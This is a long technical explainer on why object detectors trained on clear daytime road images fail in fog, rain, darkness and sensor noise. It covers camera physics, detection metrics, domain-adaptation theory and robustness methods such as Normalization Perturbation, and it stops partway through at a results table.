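# Domain style overfitting in object detectors: sensor noise, environment change and autonomous driving

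## Detectors, domains and image style

Domain style overfitting occurs when an object detector depends on the look of the images used to train it. An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "person" or "car" and a confidence score. Suppose a car's detector was trained on clear daytime photographs. At noon, it puts a box around a woman crossing at a junction. On a rainy night, the same woman crosses there in the same clothes, at the same distance from the camera, but the detector returns no box for her. The image is now darker and grainier, the wet road shines, and glare from an oncoming car's headlamps blurs her outline.

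*Prompt-Driven Dynamic Object-Centric Learning for Single Domain Generalization* (2024) includes a rainy-night image from the Diverse Weather Dataset, a driving benchmark with clear daytime images for training and four other conditions for testing. CLIP-Gap, a detector designed for unfamiliar conditions, missed a person in the image whom the paper's own detector found. The image was chosen to show the method's advantage, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens. But it does show that the pixels held enough information for some detector to find the person, so a miss at night doesn't necessarily mean that the camera recorded too little. Failures at night can come from the look of the image, from information that never reached the sensor, or from night streets containing different things. How much each contributes is harder to work out, and most of the research bears on that question.

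### From pixels to boxes

Researchers in this field still use the detector described in *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) as their standard detector for experiments. *Domain Generalization for Style-Debiased Object Detection via Label-Consistent Training across Multiple Styles* (Zhang, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) also builds on it.

The image first passes through the backbone, a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer slides small filters over its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, a feature channel, with high values where the filter's pattern is present. The shallow layers, those nearest the image, respond to edges, corners, colours and textures. The deep layers combine these into patterns closer to wheels, legs and whole objects. One backbone that Ren and colleagues tried has 13 such layers. In the last layer's output, one step on the grid corresponds to 16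 pixels in the image, so an image of 1000 by 600 pixels becomes a grid of about 60 by 40.

A small network then slides over this grid and proposes regions. At every position it starts from nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, for a total of roughly 20,000 across the image. For each anchor, it scores how likely the box is to contain an object rather than background, and computes four numbers that shift and stretch the box to fit the object better. The detector drops near-duplicate boxes, ranks the rest by score and passes up to 300 proposals to the last stage. That stage uses the backbone's features inside each proposal to assign a class or reject the box as background, and adjusts the edges again.

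The ranking matters more than one might expect. In a test on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs, Ren and colleagues passed on only the 100 top-ranked proposals and the detector scored 55.1; with 100 proposals drawn at random it scored 44.6. A pedestrian whose proposal gets a poor score in the dark can therefore drop out before the last stage has anything to classify. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of detection under changed conditions, put the dependence into an equation. With a sum over possible sets of proposals in place of the survey's integral, it reads

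$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{image}) = \sum_{\text{proposals}} p(\text{proposals} \mid \text{image}) \times p(\text{output} \mid \text{proposals, image})$$

The image comes from the new conditions, and the output is the final set of boxes and classes. The first factor on the right describes which proposals the image produces, and the second describes what the last stage outputs given those proposals. If the proposals almost never cover the pedestrian, improving the last stage will not make the detector find her. Both factors depend on the same backbone, so a disturbance in its shallow layers affects every later stage.

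Transformer detectors, of which DETR is the best known, replace anchors with a set of learned queries, each of which can become a box. Deshmukh and colleagues treat these queries as the counterpart of proposals. Transformer detectors still seem to overfit to domain style, since two of the transformer detectors that *VFM$^{4}$SDG* (2026) cites were built specifically to work outside the training conditions.

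People draw boxes on the training images by hand, and training adjusts the network's filters to reduce the sum of two errors, one for wrong classes and one for misplaced boxes. Both errors are computed only on the training images, so if those all show clear days, the sum does not measure how well the filters work in any other light.

### Scoring the boxes

Benchmarks check whether a detector's box is correct by measuring its overlap with the true box. This overlap, called intersection over union, is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around the woman is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The two share 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, so the overlap is 0.6. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) gives 0.5 as the typical threshold,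 so this box counts as correct. If the box were 14 pixels too far to the right, the overlap would be 0.48, and the box would count as a false detection and the woman as missed.

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the true objects that it found. Suppose the image contains two pedestrians and the detector returns two boxes: the one just described, with a confidence of 0.9, and one around the reflection of a street lamp, with a confidence of 0.7. Precision and recall are both 1/2. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.8 removes the lamp box, which increases precision to 1 and leaves recall at 1/2.

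Average precision (AP) combines all such thresholds into one number. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, write it as

$$AP = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\, P_n$$

where P and R are precision and recall after the detector's *n* most confident boxes. In the example the correct box comes first and contributes 0.5 × 1. The lamp box adds no recall and so contributes nothing, and AP is 0.5. Now swap the two confidence scores and leave the boxes alone. The lamp comes first, precision is only 1/2 by the time the pedestrian appears, and AP falls to 0.25. A change of light that did no more than reorder the scores could halve the result without moving a single box.

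Mean average precision (mAP) is AP averaged over the classes, and mAP50 is the version that uses the 0.5 overlap threshold. As *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) explains, the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC samples the curve at 11 fixed levels of recall, which would give the first example an AP of 0.55 instead of 0.5. Other benchmarks average over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is a much stricter test of box position.

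For degraded images there is a further average. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied 15 artificial corruptions, among them noise, blur and fog, at five severities each, and defined mean performance under corruption as

$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5} P_{c,s}$$

where *c* runs over the corruptions and *s* over the severities. This is the plain average of 75 scores. The underlying score P is AP at the 0.5 threshold for PASCAL VOC and the stricter average for COCO and Cityscapes, so an mPC figure means little until one knows the dataset and the list of corruptions. Michaelis and colleagues also divide mPC by the score on clean images. The two figures can point in opposite directions: a detector that goes from 40 to 20 keeps 50% of its performance, and one that goes from 50 to 23 keeps 46% but is still the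 better detector on the bad images.

None of these averages accounts for danger. A parked car 80 metres away and a child at the kerb each count as one object. Because mAP averages over classes, an object in a rare class carries more weight than one in a common class, but its distance and speed make no difference. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) starts from the observation that a detector that finds two of four objects has a recall of 0.5, whichever two it finds. According to *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), a false detection directly in front of the car also lowers the score about as much as one 30 metres behind it.

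Ceccarelli and Montecchi weighted each object by its distance, how close it would come to the car on its present course, and how soon it would get there. They re-scored nine detectors this way on nuScenes, a set of driving recordings, and in several settings the detector that led the ordinary ranking was no longer the preferable one. Benchmarks for changed conditions still mostly use mAP, which doesn't show whether a five-point gain at night comes from better detection of distant cars or of nearby pedestrians.

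### Domain, style and content

A domain is a set of images taken under similar conditions, such as clear daytime driving with one camera. A detector is trained on images from the source domain and tested on images from a different one, the target domain. Deshmukh and colleagues treat each domain as a probability distribution over images and their labels, and domain shift is any difference between the two distributions.

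Domain shift covers several kinds of difference. The look of the images may change, but one city may also have more pedestrians than another, the same kind of car may appear at other sizes or against other backgrounds, and one team of annotators may draw tighter boxes than the next. The survey also lists "feature misalignment", but that happens inside the network and is better thought of as a result of the other differences. Images collected at noon and images collected on a rainy night could easily differ in all of these respects, so a lower score at night is evidence of domain shift but doesn't by itself show that the look of the images caused the drop.

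The survey uses the statistical term covariate shift for changes in appearance alone, where the images change but the relation between an image and its correct labels stays the same. Images can still lose information under this definition. For example, a black patch may equally be a person or empty pavement, in which case no detector can do better than guess.

Style means the overall look of an image, its brightness, contrast, colour and texture. Content means which objects are where. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, call the two "somewhat separable", and their method for repainting a photograph in the manner of any chosen picture depends on it. They measure style by channel statistics, the mean and standard deviation of one feature channel over one image. For a channel with values *x* on a grid of height *H* and width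 *W*, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, these are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} x_{hw}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}(x_{hw}-\mu)^2}$$

Why should two such crude numbers capture a style? Take a channel that responds to vertical edges and has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 at four positions. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation 2.24. If dusk halves every response, the values become 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12. Subtract the mean in each case, divide by the standard deviation, and both sets turn into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The pattern of strong and weak edges, which is content, has survived untouched, and the whole difference between day and dusk sat in the two statistics. Huang and Belongie use this in reverse. They remove the statistics of a photograph *x* and put in those of a style image *y*,

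$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y)$$

and a second network turns the altered features back into a picture.

Huang and Belongie also tested whether channel statistics reflect more than contrast. A style-transfer network that normalises these statistics separately for each image learned faster than one that normalises them over a whole batch. This advantage remained when they first gave all the training images the same contrast, but it shrank a great deal when they first gave them all the same style. This is decent evidence that channel statistics reflect aspects of style beyond contrast, although it comes from style transfer and not from pedestrian detection.

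Style and content are harder to separate in real road images than in the four-number example. Headlamps brighten one patch of the image and leave the next one black. A crowded pavement raises the mean of any channel that responds to people, even though the crowd is content. Cityscapes and Foggy Cityscapes probably come closest to a pure change of style in road images, because Foggy Cityscapes adds computed fog to the Cityscapes street photographs without moving any cars. Even there, dense fog hides some of the distant cars.

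### Overfitting to a style

An overfitted network does well on its training images but badly on new images of the same kind. The usual way to detect this is to test the network on images held back from training. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) distinguish overfitting from shortcuts, which are rules that work on the held-back images but fail on data of a different kind. In their toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left. It did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed because it had learned to identify stars by their location instead of their appearance.

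A style-overfitted detector can likewise score well on noon photographs it was not trained on and still miss a woman in the rain, so the standard test on held-out images from the same conditions will not reveal the problem. Training on more noon photographs may not fix it either, since Geirhos and colleagues point out that shortcuts persist in very large datasets.

Zhang and colleagues call the dependence on style shortcut learning, but the comparison seems a little loose. In the toy case, position indicated the answer, whereas noon light falls on people and lamp posts alike, so it doesn't help tell them apart. Some of the dependence may be a true shortcut, for example if the detector relies on a clothing texture that shows only in daylight. The rest may simply arise because later layers are fitted to the range of values that daytime images produce and work less well when that range shifts.

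The term "domain style overfitting" comes from Fan, Segu and colleagues' *Normalization Perturbation* (2022), whose experiments concentrate on the shallow layers. They use it again in the version for the 2023 ICLR machine-learning conference, *Towards Robust Object Detection Invariant to Real-World Domain Shifts*. They attribute style differences to changes in the environment, such as weather and time of day, and to sensor noise, the random variation in pixel values caused by the light itself and the camera's electronics. Much of the same work is published under the terms covariate shift or domain generalisation.

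Engineers can prepare a detector for new conditions during training or update it while it is in use. Single-domain generalisation keeps to the noon images but changes the training so that the detector also works in conditions those images don't show. Domain adaptation adds rainy-night images to the training, without labelled boxes. Test-time adaptation updates the detector on the images it encounters in use. These are also unlabelled, so there are no correct answers to confirm that an update helped.

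## What light, weather and the camera do to an image

Light from the woman at the junction passes through air and a lens before the sensor measures it, and a processor then turns the measurements into a colour picture. Each of these stages can change her image. A calculation on the finished picture could in principle reverse some of these changes, but others leave nothing in the pixels to distinguish her from the wall behind her.

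### Noise at the sensor

While the shutter is open, each pixel of the sensor collects photons and turns a fraction of them into electrons. The camera converts this charge into a voltage, amplifies it and rounds it to a whole number. Photons arrive at random moments, so two exposures of the same motionless street give slightly different counts. The 2021 camera-testing standard from the European Machine Vision Association (EMVA) treats the count as a Poisson variable, whose variance equals its average. If a pixel collects *N* electrons on average, its count therefore fluctuates by about √*N*. This photon noise comes from the light itself, so every camera has it.

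The circuits that read out the charge add read noise, with a standard deviation of *r* electrons however bright or dark the scene. The two variances add up. Leaving out a small rounding error, the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{N + r^2}}$$

Suppose *r* is 3. A pixel on a sunlit coat might collect 10,000 electrons, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 100, so the noise is about 1% of the signal. If the same pixel collects 25 electrons at night, the ratio is 25/√34, or about 4, and the noise is nearly a quarter of the signal. The night picture looks grainier because the signal has shrunk 400-fold, while the noise has shrunk only 17-fold, from 100 electrons to about 6.

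A camera can brighten a dark picture by raising its gain (the ISO setting), but this multiplies signal and noise alike. The gain therefore cancels out of the EMVA formula, except in the rounding error. *Noise-Aware Merging of High Dynamic Range Image Stacks without Camera Calibration* (2020) also separates out the noise that enters after the amplifier, which a higher gain makes smaller relative to the signal. Higher gain can't supply missing photons, so the camera needs a wider lens opening, which leaves less of the scene in focus, or a longer exposure, which blurs anything that moves. A car at 50 km/h travels about 46 centimetres during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second.

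Pixel size and power-supply noise both affect images from car cameras. *Characterisation of CMOS Image Sensor Performance in Low Light Automotive Applications* (Gilroy, O'Dwyer and Bortoleto, 2020) points out that fitting more pixels on a chip of the same size makes each one smaller, so it gathers less light. Halving the width of the night-time pixel above would cut its 25 electrons to about 6 and its signal-to-noise ratio to 1.6. Gilroy and colleagues also covered a camera's lens, fed electrical noise into the sensor's power supply and measured the horizontal stripes that appeared in the images. The most harmful noise frequencies differed between sensor models.

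The simple formula omits such stripes. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) adds a term for noise that a whole row of pixels shares, and replaces the bell curve for read noise with a more flexible distribution. These refinements matter most in the darkest images, where the simple formula probably underestimates the noise. They hardly matter in daylight, because photon noise is then much larger than the other noise.

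### What the image signal processor does

Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so the raw data contains only one colour per pixel. The image signal processor (ISP) fills in the other two and adjusts the result, mostly to make it look good to people.

Bammey, Nikoukhah and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools*, followed the noise of one camera through its image processing steps. In the raw readings, the noise at each pixel is independent of the noise at its neighbours. Demosaicing fills in the two missing colours at each pixel from the pixels around it, so an error in one reading affects several pixels and their noise is no longer independent. White balance multiplies each colour by a constant so that grey objects look grey, which raises the noise in each colour by a different amount. A further colour conversion mixes the three channels, which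 links their noise as well, as *NeRF in the Dark* (2021) describes, and the fine grain turns into coloured blotches.

Blotches are harder to remove than grain. Averaging 16 pixels with independent noise reduces the noise by a factor of 4. If demosaicing has made the noise identical within each block of four pixels (an exaggeration), those 16 pixels contain only four independent readings, and averaging them reduces the noise by only a factor of 2. Partly for this reason, cameras commonly remove noise before demosaicing, according to *Combining Pre- and Post-Demosaicking Noise Removal for RAW Video* (2024). A denoiser is designed to smooth variation that looks random and keep edges. When the edge of a dark coat is fainter than the noise, the denoiser may well smooth the coat away.

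Tone mapping comes next, brightening shadows and compressing highlights. A common curve raises each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 1/2.2. This curve is about eleven times as steep at 1% of full brightness as at 80%, so it stretches noise in the shadows about eleven times as much. At the bright end, it merges values that the sensor recorded as different. *Invertible Image Signal Processing* (2021) describes a sensor with 16,384 brightness levels, the top 71 of which all become the same maximum white. Most modern ISPs also adapt the curve to local contrast, as *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) notes, so equal sensor readings from two parts of a street can produce different pixel values. JPEG compression comes last and discards much of the finest detail in each block of 8 by 8 pixels. Bammey and colleagues found less noise after compression than before,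 but compression also removes fine texture.

The noise in a finished night photograph is blotchy, coloured, strongest in the shadows and partly smoothed over. It looks rather different from the independent random values that a common laboratory test adds to a finished daytime photograph.

The ISP also explains much of why two cameras give the same scene different styles. In *MetaISP*, Souza and Heidrich (2024) photographed two scenes with three phones. The pictures looked very similar when they processed all the raw readings with one simple open-source ISP, but the phones' built-in ISPs gave clearly different colours and shading. They conclude that the ISP determines a phone's colours more than the sensor does. They compared the pictures by eye, and the balance may differ for car cameras because phone makers tune their ISPs to produce attractive pictures. *Comprehensive Modeling of Camera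 Spectral and Color Behavior* (2025) places more emphasis on how each camera responds to different wavelengths. It shows that six cameras render one scene with visibly different brightness, and suggests that software tuned to one camera may need retraining for another. Either way, a car manufacturer that changes its camera supplier or updates the ISP changes the style of every image, even if the streets are the same.

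Souza and Heidrich's network can render a single raw image in the style of any of the three phones. It stores each phone's look as a short list of numbers, which it uses partly to scale the feature channels. This resembles how Huang and Belongie handled the style of paintings, and it suggests that channel statistics can capture much of a camera's look.

### Fog

Fog scatters some of the light from an object out of its path to the camera, and scatters daylight from elsewhere into that path. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used the standard formula for both effects to make Foggy Cityscapes:

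$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

Here *J* is the brightness of a point in clear air, *I* is its brightness in fog, and *A* is the brightness of the fog itself. The share of the point's light that gets through is *t*, which falls as the distance *d* or the fog's density *β* increases.

If the woman is 50 metres away in fog with *β* = 0.02 per metre, then *t* = e⁻¹, or about 0.37. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, her coat has a brightness of 0.2, the wall just behind her 0.5 and the fog 0.9. The coat becomes 0.2 × 0.37 + 0.9 × 0.63 = 0.64, and the wall becomes 0.75. Both are brighter, but the difference between them has dropped from 0.30 to 0.11, which is 37% of what it was. The fog adds the same amount to both, so this difference doesn't depend on the fog's brightness, *A*.

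Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is about 3/*β*, or 150 metres here. Sakaridis and colleagues note that fog is defined as visibility under 1 kilometre, so *β* must be at least 0.003. The thickest fog in *FogDrive* (2026), a set of simulated drives, has a *β* of 0.06 and a visibility of 50 metres, and would leave the woman only a twentieth of her contrast. These figures hold only when distance is in metres. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) mentions work with *β* values of 2 to 4, but those values use a different depth scale, so they don't mean the fog is a hundred times thicker.

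The formula assumes even fog and the same *A* everywhere. Sakaridis and colleagues say that *A* is generally uniform only by day. At night, street lamps light up the fog around them, and the car's headlamps light up the fog ahead. Computing the fog also requires a distance for every pixel, and *SynFog* (2024) points to holes and sudden jumps in Foggy Cityscapes where the distance estimates were wrong.

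### Rain, wet lenses and headlamps

Heavy rain makes distant objects look greyer, much as fog does, and nearby drops leave streaks across the image. Each streak covers few pixels and is usually gone by the next frame. A drop on the lens or windscreen degrades the image more because it stays in place, out of focus, and bends light from other parts of the street into the patch it covers. Wet asphalt reflects lamps and cars, and a detector can misidentify the reflections as real objects.

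At night, lamps and shadows can differ in brightness by more than a sensor can record at once. Each pixel can hold only a limited charge, and *Deep Camera* (Ratnasingam, 2019) describes how bright regions exceed this limit while shadows barely register. A headlamp and the white bonnet beside it give the same reading if both fill their pixels to the limit.

Glare can hide a person even where no pixel overflows. Suppose the woman's coat yields 50 electrons per pixel and the background 25. With a read noise of 3, the noise on the coat is about 8 electrons, so the difference of 25 stands out. Then light from an oncoming headlamp scatters inside the lens and adds 2,000 electrons to every pixel on and around her. Software can subtract 2,000 from each pixel and restore the average brightness exactly, but the photon noise of the scattered light remains. That noise is about 45 electrons, which makes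 the difference of 25 too small to detect unless the software can average over many pixels. The automotive image quality standard from IEEE (2025) covers this scattered light, called flare, along with noise, dynamic range and the flicker of lamps.

### Which changes can be undone

The fog formula gives an exact answer in one simple case. Suppose everything in the image is at the same distance, so that *t* is the same for every pixel. If a colour channel has mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* in clear air, its values in fog have

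$$\mu' = t\mu + (1-t)A, \qquad \sigma' = t\sigma$$

Subtract the new mean from each foggy pixel and divide by the new standard deviation:

$$\frac{I-\mu'}{\sigma'} = \frac{tJ + (1-t)A - t\mu - (1-t)A}{t\sigma} = \frac{J-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The fog is gone from the result, just as dusk was in the earlier four-number example. A detector that fails on such an image fails because of style, since the image still contains all the information it needs. The same holds for the output of any single filter in the network's first layer, before any non-linear steps, because a filter only multiplies pixels by fixed weights and adds them up.

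With a real ISP, a shift and a rescaling no longer remove quite all of the fog, because the tone curve is nonlinear. The curve is still reversible, apart from rounding and clipped highlights, so the information is still in the image.

Noise behaves differently because rescaling cannot remove it. Adding random values with mean zero and standard deviation *s* to the clear image leaves the mean at *μ* but raises the variance from *σ*² to *σ*² + *s*². Even a blank wall, where *σ* is zero, now has a variance of *s*², all of it from the noise. Rescaling can restore the original standard deviation, but it shrinks the scene and the noise by the same factor. If *σ* and *s* are both 10 grey levels, the total standard deviation is 14.1, and rescaling it to 10 leaves the scene and the noise at 7.1 each. Both channel statistics then match those of the clear image, but the noise is as strong relative to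 the scene as it was before rescaling.

Fan and colleagues count sensor noise among the causes of style differences, and they are partly right. Many channels in these networks pass on only positive values. If one of them responds to fine texture, it outputs zero on a blank wall without noise. With noise, it fires at random, and its average output rises to about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the noise in that channel. A detector could learn to discount this shift in style. But it cannot learn which of the random responses come from a faint edge and which from chance. Noise therefore harms a detector both by shifting the style and by obscuring faint edges, and a lower score on noisy images doesn't by itself separate the two effects.

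Most real fog lies between these cases, because a street has depth. At *β* = 0.02, a car 10 metres away keeps 82% of its contrast, the woman at 50 metres 37% and a house at 100 metres 14%. Two walls with the same true brightness of 0.5, one at 10 metres and one at 100, have brightnesses of 0.57 and 0.85 in the image. No single shift and rescaling of the whole image can make them equal again. Someone who knew the distance at every pixel could still solve the formula for *J*, so depth alone destroys no information. But this requires dividing by *t* at each pixel, which also multiplies the noise by about 2.7 at 50 metres and 20 at 150.

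How much this matters depends on the photon count. If a brightness of 1 corresponds to 10,000 electrons, the coat and the wall differ by 3,000 electrons in clear air, with a noise of 45 on the coat. In the fog at 50 metres they differ by 1,100 with a noise of 80. The coat is still easy to tell from the wall, so at this distance the fog is a change of style. If the woman and the wall were 150 metres away, the difference would be 150 electrons and the noise 93. At 250 metres the difference would be 20 electrons and the noise 95. The fog would then cause a loss of information, because a detector would have to average over hundreds of pixels to see her, and she may not cover that many at that distance.

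Computed fog probably understates the loss. Sakaridis and colleagues start from a finished clear photograph, so the formula multiplies the photograph's noise by *t* along with the scene. In the example at 50 metres, this leaves noise of about 16 electrons instead of 80, and the coat stands out from the noise as well as it did in clear air. Rounding and the ISP complicate these figures, but Foggy Cityscapes still seems closer to a pure change of style than a real foggy street would be.

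The same comparison can be made for darkness. Dividing the values of a daytime photograph by 100 turns a pixel of 10,000 electrons with a noise of 100 into one of 100 electrons with a noise of 1. A camera in a hundredth of the light would also record 100 electrons, but with a noise of about 10. Only the divided image can be brightened back to the original. In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) darkened raw images by plain division and by a method that also reproduces the sensor's noise at the lower light level. With the second method, a person detector's scores were closer to its scores on real dark images.

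Very low light can remove all the information needed to recognise an object. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 pictures on a screen in a dark room and took about 202,000 photographs of them, with the room lights on or off and with various settings for gain, exposure time and lens opening. Some of the photographs had lost the features needed to recognise the object, and Baek and colleagues stress that later processing cannot recover signal the sensor did not record. In Pais and colleagues' simulation, the detector found nobody once the average signal inside a person's box fell below 3.5 electrons per pixel. At about that level, the formula with *r* = 3 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, though the match may be a coincidence because their camera's read noise could differ. They also did not brighten these dark, noisy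 images, and doing so might have let the detector find some of the people.

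## How the training style enters the network's features

When an image contains enough information to find a person and the detector still misses them, the cause is the detector's learned weights. If all the training images share one style, a detector that relies on that style makes no more errors on them than one that ignores it, so training does not push the detector to ignore style.

### A dependence that training doesn't penalise

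Suppose a very simple detector scores each box from two inputs: *e*, the strength of person-like edges in the box, and *s*, the overall brightness of the image. It reports a person if the score is above zero:

$$\text{score} = 2e + vs + b$$

Every training image has *s* = 1, and the detector gets them all right when *v* + *b* = −3. One solution is *v* = 0 and *b* = −3, which ignores brightness. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, instead reaches *v* = *b* = −1.5 if both weights start at zero. It changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. Here *v* multiplies a brightness that is always 1, and *b* in effect multiplies a constant 1, so the two receive identical updates.

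On a training image, a pedestrian with *e* = 2 then scores 1 and a lamp post with *e* = 1 scores −1, so the detector classifies both correctly. In fog that raises the brightness to 1.8, the pedestrian scores 4 − 2.7 − 1.5 = −0.2, and the detector misses her. At night, with a brightness of 0.2, the lamp post scores 2 − 0.3 − 1.5 = 0.2 and becomes a false detection. The edge strengths stay the same, so the change in brightness alone causes both errors.

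Real daytime photographs vary somewhat in brightness, so they provide some information about the right value of *v*. But the range is narrow, and a real network has millions of weights that can combine to make it depend on style in less obvious ways.

### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do in a new domain. It applies to a classifier *h* that answers yes or no. Leaving out a term for the uncertainty of working with finite samples, it is

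$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

The error rates of *h* on the source and target domains are *ε*<sub>S</sub> and *ε*<sub>T</sub>. The last term, *λ*, is the smallest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier of the same kind can achieve. The divergence *d* compares how often two classifiers disagree in each domain, for whichever pair makes the difference largest:

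$$d(S,T) = 2\,\sup_{h,h'}\,\bigl|P_S(h \neq h') - P_T(h \neq h')\bigr|$$

In the example above, the solution that ignores brightness and the one that uses it agree on every training image. If they disagree on 40% of foggy images, half the divergence is at least 0.4.

To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the classifier with the smallest total error on source and target images. On target images, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of *d*, they disagree on target images at most ½*d* more often than on source images. On source images, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens on at most a fraction *ε*<sub>S</sub>(*h*) + *ε*<sub>S</sub>(*h*\*) of the images. The target error of *h* is therefore at most its source error plus ½*d* plus *λ*, where *λ* is the sum of *h*\*'s source and target errors.

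A good score on held-out noon photographs means only that the first term is small. The other two terms roughly correspond to style and lost information. If the target images have lost the information needed to classify them, no classifier gets them right reliably, and *λ* is large. In style overfitting, *λ* is small because some classifier would work in both domains, but *d* is large because many classifiers that look equally good at noon behave differently in fog. The correspondence is only rough because a different mix of objects can also raise *d*.

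The bound helps explain why a source-trained detector can fail, but it is of little use for predicting how badly. With a source error of 0.05, a *λ* of 0.08 and a half-divergence of 0.4, the target error could be anywhere from 0 to 0.53. The divergence comes from the worst pair of classifiers, and training may produce neither of them. Computing *λ* also requires labels from the target domain, which an engineer in this position doesn't have. A detector outputs a list of scored boxes, so its average precision isn't the kind of error rate used in the theorem.

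In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) tested the bound on about 12,000 image classifiers, trained on rotated digits and on photographs and drawings of objects. They measured the rank correlation between the bound and the classifiers' target error, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. The best version of the bound reached 0.51 with *λ* included and about 0.15 without it. The error on held-out source images alone reached 0.71. In most cases *λ* was small, and the divergence made the bound loose. They illustrate the reason with two domains that lie side by side. A classifier can easily tell the domains apart, but a single boundary separates the classes in both. Clear and foggy photographs are just as easy to tell apart, and a detector that ignored brightness might still do well on both.

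### Texture and shape

The best-known early evidence that training images determine which cues a network uses comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 images in which shape and texture pointed to different answers, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and showed them to people and to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, which detectors often use as their backbone, chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks between 17.2% and 42.9%.

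Networks may rely on texture because they can do well in training on ImageNet without using whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified network that could combine evidence only from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of a cat. Its top five guesses still included the right class for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. When they repainted ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, using the adaptive instance normalisation of Huang and Belongie, the restricted network scored only 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape in 81% of the conflicts between shape and texture. It also handled nearly every distortion they tried better than the original did, including added noise and changed contrast, but it did worse on blurred images.

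They then used these networks as backbones for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC 2007. Training on both ordinary and repainted photographs, with a final round on the ordinary ones, raised mAP50 from 70.7 to 75.1. But the backbone trained only on repainted images scored 70.6, despite its strong reliance on shape. Reliance on shape is therefore not enough to improve detection, and the variety of the training images may contribute as much to the gain.

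Later work has weakened the claim that convolutional networks are biased towards texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) distinguished the shape information in a network's features from the shape information used in its decisions, and found that architectures with better ImageNet scores generally had less texture bias. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues object that the conflict test shows which of two cues a network favours but not by how much, so a network that relied on texture only slightly more than on shape could still choose texture every time. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour and measured how much the network's performance fell. By this measure, convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, and modern training methods or architectures reduce that reliance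 considerably. They also found that networks for medical images depend more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

The finding that a network's features depend on its training data has held up better than the specific claim about texture. The dispute over texture matters less for road images, because local shape and texture both consist of fine detail, which noise and fog degrade. Texture bias also differs from style overfitting, because the texture of an elephant's skin helps to identify the animal, unlike noon light.

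### The gap between domains, stage by stage

Fan and colleagues studied the same question in object detectors trained on road images. They trained Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes, a set of daytime photographs from mostly German cities, and tested it on other Cityscapes images, on Foggy Cityscapes and on BDD100K, a large collection of American driving videos recorded in varied weather and at all hours. The backbone was a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. As is common in object detection, they froze the first two of its five stages, or groups of layers, so training on Cityscapes changed only the later ones.

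All the scores in the table are mAP50. "Colour augmentation" means random colour changes, conversion to greyscale, blurring and partial inversion of brightness. The last three rows use a method called Normalization Perturbation.

| Training on Cityscapes | Cityscapes | Foggy Cityscapes | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, stages 1 and 2 frozen | 58.1 | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| No frozen stages | 59.5 | 16.3 | 20.5 |
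| Repainted training images | 51.9 | 30.4 | 26.0 |
| Colour augmentation | 57.2 | 35.5 | 30.5 |
| Normalization Perturbation (NP) | 58.7 | 44.0 | 30.1 |
| NP with colour augmentation | 57.6 | 45.2 | 32.6 |
| NP+ with colour augmentation | 58.3 | 46.3 | 32.8 |

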